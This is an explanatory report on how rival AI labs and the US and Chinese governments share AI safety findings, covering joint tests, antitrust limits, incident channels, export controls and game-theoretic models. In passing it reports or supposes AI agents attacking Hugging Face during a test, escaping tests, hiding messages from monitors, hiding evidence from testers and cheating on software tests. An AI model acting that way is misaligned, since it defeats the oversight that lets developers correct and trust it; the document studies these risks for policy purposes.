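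The companies published their findings on the same day in August. No model appeared to be seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), and OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often, in some cases giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) adds that o3, o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks, while GPT-4.1 was more susceptible. The results for o4-mini are compatible, since a model can resist a trick and still agree to a harmful request made openly.

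Each company gained tests it had not designed. This matters because a developer that keeps correcting its model until it passes the same tests may end up with a model that has only learned those tests. Neither company had to hand over a training method, but each probably revealed some of its test questions, since its rival could record the inputs its own model received.

The stakes were also lower because, by the time the results came out, OpenAI (2025) had already launched GPT-5, which it said was much less prone to flattery and to making things up. Testing unreleased models would have been more useful because the developer could have fixed the faults before release.

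### What stays private, and why

The companies mostly keep back their full training recipes, their unreleased models and exactly how their safeguards work. They have several reasons besides protecting profits. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It also advises governments not to let participation in a sharing scheme trigger a duty to report to regulators, because companies would then share less.

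Suppose Alder discovers that its model has hidden evidence from testers. If Alder publishes the finding, customers may leave and newspapers may report that its AI is out of control, even if every competitor has the same problem. Alder can avoid most of the bad publicity by telling only the other Forum members. The online comment about the Forum makes this point and suggests that a company's lawyers and press officers may approve a private disclosure when they would block a public one.

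When companies share a safety finding privately, independent researchers cannot check it, and a small developer with the same problem may never hear of it.

Some secrecy protects the public. If Alder sends a working jailbreak to five competitors, they can use it to repair their models, but publishing it would also help attackers. This reason applies much less to a training method that makes models honest, so a company that withholds one is more likely to be protecting its product.

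### When rivals trade know-how

Engineers in other industries have long shared secrets with competitors. For *Cooperation Between Competing Firms*, Eric von Hippel (1986) interviewed people at American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces, and found that process engineers exchanged proprietary know-how through very active informal networks. An engineer with a problem would ask someone at another mill, who often helped in the expectation of getting help later.

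Von Hippel analysed these exchanges as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by withholding but both do worse if both withhold. In a simple version, Alder and Birch each know something the other does not. Each piece of knowledge earns a company $r$ if it can use it, and a further $e$ if its competitor cannot. Alder's earnings are then:

| | Birch shares | Birch withholds |
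|---|---|---|
| Alder shares | $2r$ | $r$ |
| Alder withholds | $2r + e$ | $r + e$ |

Alder earns $e$ more by withholding, whatever Birch does. But if $r$ is greater than $e$, each company earns more when both share ($2r$) than when both withhold ($r + e$). Companies that expect to need each other again can therefore have a reason to share.

Suppose that for warnings about jailbreaks, $r$ is 5 million dollars and $e$ is 1 million. Each company earns 10 million if both share and 6 million if neither does. For methods of training honest models, $r$ might also be 5 million, but $e$ might be 12 million, because customers would choose the only honest model. Each company then earns 10 million if both share and 17 million if neither does. AI companies roughly follow this pattern, since the Forum's agreement covers jailbreaks and leaves out most training methods.

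A steel minimill lost little when a competitor's furnace broke down, but an accident at Birch can damage trust in Alder too. If Birch's use of the knowledge reduces that harm to Alder by $h$, withholding earns Alder only $e - h$ more than sharing. When $h$ is greater than $e$, Alder should share even if Birch never gives anything back.

Other differences make sharing harder. The steel engineers could judge for themselves whether a favour was worth doing, and informal trading took almost no effort. The AI companies needed about a year of work with lawyers to agree on three categories. A few large developers also compete for many of the same customers, which makes exclusive knowledge more valuable.

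Jeremy Stein's *Conversations among Competitors* (2008) offers another explanation for honest exchange. In his model, two competitors take turns developing an idea, and each can think of the next improvement only if it knows the other's latest thought. A competitor that keeps quiet or lies therefore cuts off the ideas it hopes to hear in return.

For example, suppose Alder has a half-finished method for detecting when a model is lying. Telling its rival Birch would cost Alder 4 million dollars in business, but there is a 50 per cent chance that Birch will reply with an improvement worth 12 million to Alder. The expected benefit is 6 million, so Alder shares the method. At a 25 per cent chance, the expected benefit would be 3 million and Alder would withhold it.

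Stein also found that undeveloped ideas can travel far through a network of competitors, while more valuable ones stay within small groups. Sharing in AI safety looks similar in some respects, with general ideas appearing in public papers and six companies exchanging jailbreak collections among themselves.

His condition holds best for attacks and tests, because each company meets different attackers and invents different tests, so each can often add to what the other knows. It holds less well when one company is far ahead. If Birch has nothing to add to Alder's research, the only thing Alder gains from the conversation is a safer competitor. Automated research could weaken the condition further, because a company whose AI systems can develop an idea on their own needs a competitor's ideas less.

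### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to do more than exchange information with rivals. It worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most work, could become a race without time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

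A promise to stop competing with the leading AI company and help it instead could make a race safer. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a larger lead can take more care. If the company in second place kept such a promise and lent the leader its researchers, the leader would have less reason to neglect safety, unless a third company was close behind.

OpenAI kept the power to decide whether its promise to stop competing applied. It could judge that a competitor was not safety-conscious enough, or that the competitor had only a 40 per cent chance of success. The promise becomes harder to keep as OpenAI grows, because investors, customers and employees would all lose something if it did. An agreement to stop competing could also raise antitrust objections.

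OpenAI published *Our principles* in April 2026. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles did not mention stepping aside and concluded that the company would no longer do so. *Our principles* acknowledges that OpenAI has become far more influential and promises openness about changes to its principles. The old charter, including its promise to step aside, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

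The promise is therefore still in writing, but a competitor would be unwise to rely on it. A company that meant to keep it would have good reason to repeat it in its newest principles and to name an outsider to decide when it applied.

### Antitrust limits in the United States and Europe

Companies want more certainty about antitrust law, even for technical exchanges that carry little legal risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that Anthropic has asked regulators which kinds of safety coordination they permit. Meserole has asked for similar clarity about export controls, since a technical warning sent to a foreign researcher might count as an export.

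In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some legal protection. Courts must weigh a joint project's benefits against its harm to competition. If companies notify the government of the project and later lose a lawsuit over it, they pay only the plaintiffs' actual losses instead of the usual three times as much. The Act would help Alder and Birch if they developed a safety test together, but probably not if they agreed to delay their next models.

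According to a Lawfare article, a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure the industry could take, but it is also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns. A company can lawfully pause alone, but doing so may simply send its customers to a competitor.

The European Union has similar rules, and they apply to American companies whose agreements affect the European market. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. An agreement can escape the ban if it meets four conditions:

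- It improves production or promotes technical progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- It includes no restriction that the companies could do without.
- It leaves enough competition in the market.

A shared safety test could plausibly meet all four conditions. A joint delay would find the third harder to meet, because the companies would have to show that no milder measure would work. The EU also automatically exempts many joint research agreements, but not those between competitors whose combined market share exceeds 25 per cent. The largest AI companies might well exceed this limit, depending on how regulators define the market.

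The Commission's guidelines are more lenient toward technical standards if anyone affected can take part, the process is transparent, nobody has to comply, and the standard is available on fair terms. A safety standard that three large companies wrote in private and imposed on others would fail several of these conditions.

### Amodei's proposals and the response

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do far more damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research.

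Amodei proposed that each leading company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, he proposed that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

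Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else to do so. These evaluators could give competitors a new way to share safety knowledge. Suppose the same team evaluates two rivals, Alder and Birch, and finds that rewarding Alder's model for passing software tests has taught it to cheat. With Alder's permission, the team can tell Birch to check for the same fault without describing Alder's training. But evaluators with that much access also learn secrets, and one of them might later take a job at a competitor.

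Rivals accepted different parts of Amodei's plan. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to slow down and said his company would also adopt embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test inside OpenAI.

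ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had already proposed a standards body in July, also supported the essay's direction. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected industry-wide coordination and argued that each company should make its own products safe.

Critics questioned Amodei's motives. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that stricter government rules would strengthen Anthropic and weaken its competitors. Amodei has a commercial interest in the outcome, but this does not show that he is wrong about the danger. Embedded evaluators are also a burdensome way to seek an advantage, since Anthropic opens itself to inspection first.

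Matching the use of evaluators was easier for OpenAI than matching a slower pace would be, because evaluators require a company to give up some secrecy and staff time, whereas a delay could lose it customers. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that in late November the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic renewed their calls for stricter rules and pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of some models. Because each company decided separately, the pauses avoided the antitrust problem, but nothing obliged a competitor to do the same.

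### Do smaller companies gain from standards that larger ones set?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They are modelling it on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

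李's Chinese summary of that report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives more detail on the plans. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should keep their voluntary safety promises, and accredit independent auditors. The White House had considered a public-private regulator, but the idea stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

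A small company could gain from this. Suppose Cedar, a start-up with 50 million dollars in annual sales, makes a model that is as safe as Alder's. Customers cannot check how safe the models are, so they buy from Alder, whose name they know. If an accredited auditor certifies both models, Cedar can compete on equal terms. It may also get tests that it could not have afforded to develop.

The same standard could drive Cedar out of the market if it is expensive to meet. If the required tests cost 5 million dollars a year, Cedar would have to spend 10 per cent of its sales on them, while Alder, with sales of 5 billion dollars, would spend 0.1 per cent. Cedar's burden would be smaller if the standard applied only to very capable models or if the large companies provided the tests free.

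Cedar also loses bargaining power if large customers start to insist on the certificate, because it can no longer fall back on selling an uncertified model and has to accept whatever rules the larger companies write. A vote on those rules would give Cedar some of this power back. So would a choice between several auditors, because no single auditor could then delay Cedar's release.

李 reports that some people in the industry already fear the authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. These developers may struggle to meet a rule written for companies that can monitor every user. The planners don't expect to include most of them, or Meta, in the first round of assessments, but the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Since Meta is one of the richest companies in the world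 and would still be left out at first, a company's standing may depend less on its size than on whether it helps decide what counts as a frontier model.

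## What are the United States and China exchanging on AI safety, and who gains leverage?

The United States and China have exchanged views and promises on AI safety, but neither government has said it has given the other a safety method, a test result or a warning about an incident. They have agreed to hold talks and to open a direct line for serious incidents, and American officials expect the two sides to compare ways of testing models. These talks probably haven't changed either side's bargaining power much so far. The stronger sources of leverage are American control of advanced chips and Chinese control of minerals that American industry needs.

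### Geneva and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting specifically on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House reported that they compared approaches to AI safety and that the American side raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. China's foreign ministry reported that its officials protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI and wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round.

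That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement committed both sides on paper, but it did not require either to give the other any technical information.

The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Beijing soon confirmed that it would hold a formal dialogue. Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI (South China Morning Post, 2026, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*).

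Criminals and terrorists are an easy subject for the two governments to agree on, because neither has to admit a fault in its own models. Sharing the best ways to keep thieves out is harder. If the United States taught Chinese companies to protect their models from gangs, it would also make those models harder for American intelligence agencies to reach and show a rival how American companies protect their own.

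### The September agreement

On 20 September 2026 Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, describes the September talks they led as the first AI dialogue and says the next one was being prepared within the countries' trade consultations. This arrangement may affect leverage, because officials who discuss tariffs, chips and AI safety together can easily make progress on one depend on a concession on another.

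Trump and Xi approved the arrangement at their summit in Washington a few days later. The two governments described it in similar terms:

- The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a communication channel for incidents, and a next meeting by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.
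- China's state news agency announced a dialogue to "exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", a channel for AI-related incidents, and a next round in November, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

Neither account includes a commitment by a government to disclose anything specific. Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

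The Chinese negotiators apparently saw the same gap. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that they had run short of time in September and planned to take up specific issues in November. It said the two countries should define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should also decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. The account also called for bringing more countries into the discussion.

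The second task is the one most likely to lead to a real exchange of safety knowledge. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a foreign bank. Without agreed rules, Beijing could wait to report the attack until it understood what had happened, and Washington might meanwhile mistake the attack for a deliberate Chinese operation. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours would oblige Beijing to report the incident before it knew how embarrassing it was.

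A government also cannot report an incident that it does not know about. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, a week after the Hugging Face attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's report. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, sees the lack of private-sector involvement as a weakness of the proposed alert system and doubts whether the two countries will use it effectively.

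Earlier direct lines between the two countries give that doubt some support. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful about the AI channel. He argues that the two sides don't need to trust each other first if they recognise some shared vulnerabilities. He is probably right about simple warnings, which pass on little know-how, but Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety devices suggests that more complex help would still require trust.

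### Testing practices

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. But he warned against "illusions about the differences" between the countries.

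This is the closest either government has come to promising a transfer of safety research, although "expect" is weaker than a commitment. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), a Xinhua article covering the speech, mentions the new dialogue and its aim of guarding against shared risks but leaves out the exchange of testing practices. The article is a short account of a gala dinner, so the omission does not show that Beijing disagreed, but it means the promise rests mainly on the American account.

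The value of such an exchange would depend on what officials meant by testing practices. An American official could explain that companies should test a model with and without its safeguards. Chinese developers could already learn this from published system cards, so the explanation would give away almost nothing. A method for drawing out a model's hidden hacking skills would be much more useful to both safety testers and a Chinese military unit.

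### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xi called for the two countries to strengthen "communication and coordination" on AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Trump later told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" and said both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

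As an example of these guardrails, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that this had "nothing to do with competition".

That last claim is hard to accept in full. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Requiring a human to approve each decision slows an army down, so a strict rule would do more harm to whichever army relied more on speed. The rule is also vague enough that an army could let drones choose their own targets within a battle and still say that a human had ordered the operation. In September the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous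 Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

The agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, VOA reports. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement is therefore weaker than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, which is at least in writing.

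The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN. It is unclear whether it took place as planned and, if so, whether the two sides exchanged anything beyond views. In October, when a reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred him to the department in charge, according to the Chinese financial news report *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* from 华尔街见闻.

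The table separates what the governments have promised from what they are known to have exchanged.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Known exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks and benefits of AI | Regular dialogue | Regular dialogue | Views, in Geneva and New York |
| Serious incidents | A direct channel | A direct channel | No announced warning |
| Testing before release | Bessent expects to exchange best practices | Not in Xinhua's report of his speech | None announced |
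| Military AI | Humans involved in all decisions | AI should remain under human control | None needed for the promise itself |

A government might use the incident channel without telling the public, so the last column could be incomplete. Secret warnings would still reduce the risk of an accident, but outsiders could not judge by how much.

### Does China talk because America leads?

Bessent told CNBC in May that the two countries could have productive talks "because we are in the lead". He doubted they would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that he also attributes Beijing's interest in guardrails to the American lead.

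The timing gives him some support. Anthropic's Mythos appeared in April, a month before the Beijing summit. Chow (2026) writes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Mythos's hacking ability increased concern about AI risks among senior people in both countries. China had good reason to want to know what the next American model might do to its banks and power stations.

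But the United States also wanted the talks. The American side proposed the notification system for incidents, according to Lim and Kok. Chinese commentators reverse Bessent's account, saying Washington asked for talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China agreed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, according to Asia Times (2026). Each side has an interest in presenting the other as the one that needs a deal.

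The history does not fit Bessent's claim very well either. The talks became more productive after Geneva, as the American lead shrank to the few months that Chris Meserole estimated in 2026. If a large lead made China cooperative, the Geneva talks should have gone better than the later ones. This is weak evidence against his claim, since the presidents and the models had changed too.

Nash's bargaining model also shows that being ahead improves a country's terms but does not by itself create a reason to negotiate. Suppose cooperation on AI safety would leave the United States and China with a combined 100 units of benefit. If the United States would have 60 without a deal and China 20, they gain 20 by agreeing and split it equally, so the United States ends up with 70. If the figures were reversed, they would still gain 20 by agreeing, but the United States would end up with 30.

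### Can a safety proposal be a form of containment?

Many Chinese officials and commentators suspect that American safety proposals are partly meant to keep China behind. Lim and Kok report that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told American visitors on 13 November that he wanted more cooperation on AI and opposed treating it too much as a security and political issue, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026).

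American statements give some grounds for this suspicion. In the essay where he called for a slowdown, Dario Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Bessent has said that keeping American laboratories at the frontier is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump told reporters after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins". A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether people with these views would propose a rule that let China catch up.

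However, whether a proposal contains China depends on its terms, and two kinds of slowdown could have opposite effects. Suppose the United States is at a capability level of 100 and China is at 90, and each gains 10 points every six months. If both freeze their models today, China stays 10 points behind for as long as the freeze lasts. If they instead agree to a ceiling of 120 until better safety tests exist, the United States reaches it after a year and China draws level six months later. China should therefore be wary of a freeze, but a ceiling might favor it over the United States.

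A testing requirement could also hold China back even if it applied equally to both countries. If a proper test needs thousands of advanced chips for a month, it uses a larger share of the computing power of a country that is short of chips. China could reasonably ask for access to enough computing power to run the tests, but Washington might worry that Chinese developers would use it to train models.

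None of the agreements announced in 2026 imposes a freeze, a ceiling or a testing requirement. VOA reports that Trump also opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The containment Beijing complains about most comes from chip controls, which do not depend on a safety agreement.

### Who should disclose first?

The Chinese scholar Liu Chong argues that the two countries can work together on AI safety without sharing model parameters or core technology, which would avoid some of these worries. He also argues that American companies should disclose their risks first.

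His first point is convincing for incidents. A developer could warn a rival that an agent had hidden messages in ordinary internet traffic to escape, and the rival could look for the same behaviour in its own models, without either needing the other's parameters. The two governments' interests also overlap most here, since expert judgement suggests that incident reports and shared protocols carry relatively little risk for the giver. However, some safety problems are hard to fix from a description alone.

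One argument for American companies sharing first is that they have the most capable models, so they will probably meet many new dangers before Chinese companies do. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. American warnings can also tell Chinese companies about problems they have not met yet, while Chinese warnings may describe problems that American companies have already fixed.

But American companies already publish far more about their failures than the two governments exchange. Chinese researchers can read OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's system cards. If Liu wants American companies to disclose more before Chinese companies do anything similar, he is asking the American companies for the details they have so far withheld, which are the most likely to help a rival. The United States would also learn nothing about accidents inside Chinese companies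 until those companies began disclosing them.

That wait might be long because, as the analyst Jay Kimmel points out, a state that is behind tends to resist transparency. If American officials thought China was three months behind and a joint test showed it was nine months behind, they might offer worse terms in the next negotiation or decide that tighter chip controls were working. China can avoid this by refusing the test. A leading state has less to fear from being tested, although the test might reveal a weakness.

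Silence can also hurt a state. If it refuses every test, its rival may assume it is far behind, so a state that is only slightly behind has a reason to prove it. In theory, this can lead one developer after another to disclose its position, until only the weakest stay silent. This works only if outsiders can check the claims, which they often cannot do with unreleased models.

Chinese companies are also more open than Kimmel's argument suggests. Several, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, release models that anyone can download and test, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs on their own servers. Openness can be attractive to a company that is behind, because a free model attracts users who would not pay for a weaker one. Kimmel's argument probably fits unreleased models, military uses and security failures better than finished products.

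### What each side learns from talking

Some former American officials support the talks because dialogue would reveal information about China. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July that dialogue shows where China is going with AI and its "successes and failures". According to Chow, she also asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

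This is a good argument for Washington to keep talking even if it gets no agreement. Siegfried Hecker's experience with China's nuclear weapons laboratories supports it, since the Americans lost one of their few sources of information when contact ended in 1999. But the same argument is also a reason for Beijing to be careful. A Chinese official who reads Chu's remarks may decide to send diplomats to the next meeting and keep the engineers at home, which would make the talks safer for China but less useful for preventing accidents.

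China can learn from the talks as well, because any useful question reveals something about what worries the side asking it. If American officials repeatedly ask about agents that hide their actions from monitors, their Chinese counterparts may guess that American companies are having trouble with this.

The effect on leverage depends partly on what each side gets wrong about the other. Franker talks would help China if Washington underestimates it, because they would show that China has better alternatives than the Americans thought, but they would help the United States if Washington overestimates China. Bessent said after Shenzhen that China was probably "many years behind" in its attempt to build its own chips and the technology around them. If he is right, China has a strong reason not to discuss its hardware. Even if he is wrong, China may prefer to let the Americans believe it is behind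 so that they do not tighten their controls.

### Chips and minerals

The United States restricts which chips China can buy. Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy under licence was still the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced further rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. The rules took effect three days later, on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that they require licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for companies headquartered in the United States.

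China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. China has some powerful ones. After the United States raised tariffs in April 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare-earth magnets and other products that American companies could not get elsewhere. According to Atlantic Council's *Dispatch from Beijing* (2025), these and later restrictions made the White House rush to reduce tensions, and Chinese officials who met the Council's delegation that autumn were confident about using rare earths as leverage. China also banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and later suspended the ban. The suspension was due to expire at the end of November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

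Export controls of this kind give a country leverage in talks on AI safety only if it might relax them as part of a deal. Nash's model shows why. As an invented example, suppose cooperation on safety would leave the two countries with a combined 100 units, each would have 30 without a deal, and each country's export restrictions leave the other 10 units worse off for as long as they last.

| Restrictions | Total with a deal | United States without a deal | China without a deal | American share | Chinese share |
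|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Chip controls that a deal would end | 100 | 30 | 20 | 55 | 45 |
| Chip controls that stay whatever happens | 90 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| Chip and mineral controls that a deal would end | 100 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

If the United States offers to lift its chip controls, its share rises from 50 to 55. A Chinese mineral ban of equal weight cancels this advantage. If the United States keeps the controls whatever China does, China loses 10 and the United States gains nothing in the negotiation. The United States may still prefer to keep them because they help it stay ahead, but it cannot use the same restriction both to hold China back permanently and to obtain Chinese cooperation on safety.

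American policy seems mixed. Bessent presents the restrictions as a way to protect the American lead. But American media reported that Trump had put off tougher limits, and he told reporters that he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". According to Head Topics, he has also suggested letting China buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips after two or three years, once newer products have overtaken them. The United States appears willing to bargain over the timing of some controls, but not to give up its lead in chips.

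Permission to buy the H200 may be worth less in a bargain than it first appears. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of these chips because they were trying to build their own. If they succeed, American leverage will shrink. Many Chinese commentators predict this, arguing that further restrictions will only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

Chip controls also discourage Chinese companies from disclosing safety problems. A useful incident report might include where a model was running and how many chips of what type it was using. If a Chinese company reported that an agent had escaped from a data centre in Malaysia where the company was renting American chips, American engineers would learn about the fault, but the report would also show the Commerce Department which data centre to investigate. The company could leave out the hardware details, but then other developers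 might not be able to tell whether their own systems were at risk. An agreement not to use incident reports to enforce export controls could reduce this fear if China believed the United States would honour it.

### Distillation and the fear of copying

Two weeks before the September summit, three US government agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. According to Lim and Kok, the agencies thought the Chinese government had probably known about the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless".

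The dispute makes joint testing between the two countries much harder. If a Chinese company sends an American model 50,000 difficult questions to test whether the model gives dangerous advice, the company receives 50,000 answers that it could also use to train its own model. The American company could run the test itself and send back only the scores, but the Chinese testers would then have to trust that the scores were accurate. OpenAI and Anthropic took a similar risk when they tested each other's models in 2025, but either could have sued the other for misusing the results.

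The accusation also gives Chinese companies a reason to keep quiet about faults in their models. Distillation can copy some of a model's behavior, including its mistakes. If Moonshot AI reported that its model made the same unusual error as Anthropic's Fable, American officials might treat the report as evidence of copying and respond with sanctions.

Washington has accused some of the companies it would most need to work with. These companies build some of China's most capable models and know the most about how those models fail. Some Alibaba staff contributed to the Singapore Consensus. American companies can still meet the accused companies at conferences, but their own lawyers are likely to be nervous about more detailed exchanges.

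George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, expects the two governments to leave distillation for later meetings, once they have built some trust. This would let them agree on easier matters first. But if they wait too long, each new accusation of distillation could make companies on both sides more reluctant to share even simple warnings.

### When Washington suspended access to Anthropic's models

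In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which cut off foreign users for 18 days. Anthropic had already barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services, so the controls mainly affected users elsewhere. But Chinese officials could see that Washington was able to block foreign access to an American model at short notice.

This weakens one of the safest ways for the United States to help a rival, which is to let it use a monitoring tool without handing over the code. Chinese developers who relied on such a tool would have to expect that the US government might cut off their access, perhaps during a dispute about chips or Taiwan.

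American companies also have to consider their own government's export rules. They were already unsure whether a technical warning sent abroad counts as an export, and the rules might now change before their lawyers have an answer, so the easiest choice is to say nothing. Washington could change this by stating in advance that companies may send certain kinds of safety warning abroad without a licence, even while it restricts the models.

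## Under what conditions does sharing between rivals last?

Rivals keep sharing safety research for as long as each expects to gain more from future exchanges than it would gain by stopping. This is a self-enforcing agreement, meaning that the parties keep it out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. Governments usually have to rely on such agreements because no court can make them share. Companies often do too, because a contract that obliges Birch to keep Alder's method confidential can hardly oblige it to report a fault that only Birch knows about.

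### Repeated exchange

Nash's bargaining formula describes a single deal, but a company that withholds something from a rival today may receive nothing tomorrow.

Suppose Alder and Birch exchange safety findings every quarter. Making a disclosure costs a company $c$, and the disclosure it receives in return is worth $v$. If either company withholds its findings, the other stops sharing for good. Let $d$ be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with the present one, and $q$ the chance that the race ends before the next round takes place. Sharing is then self-enforcing when:

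$$d(1-q) \geq \frac{c}{v}$$

To see why, write $w$ for $d(1-q)$. A company that always shares gets $v-c$ in every round, which is worth $(v-c)/(1-w)$ in total. A company that withholds gets $v$ once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good as withholding when $w$ is at least $c/v$.

The two companies can have very different thresholds. In the example below, both have a $d$ of 0.9, but Alder is ahead. Alder loses more from its disclosures than Birch does, because they help Birch catch up, and it learns less from Birch's.

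| | Cost of disclosing ($c$) | Value of the rival's disclosure ($v$) | Threshold ($c/v$) | Stops sharing when $q$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, the leader | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 17% |
| Birch, the laggard | 1 | 6 | 0.17 | 81% |

Alder, the company in the lead, is the first to stop sharing. If both companies come to think there is a one in five chance that the race will be over by next quarter, Alder stops, although Birch would be willing to continue. A belief that AI is about to improve very quickly can therefore end an exchange even if nobody has cheated.

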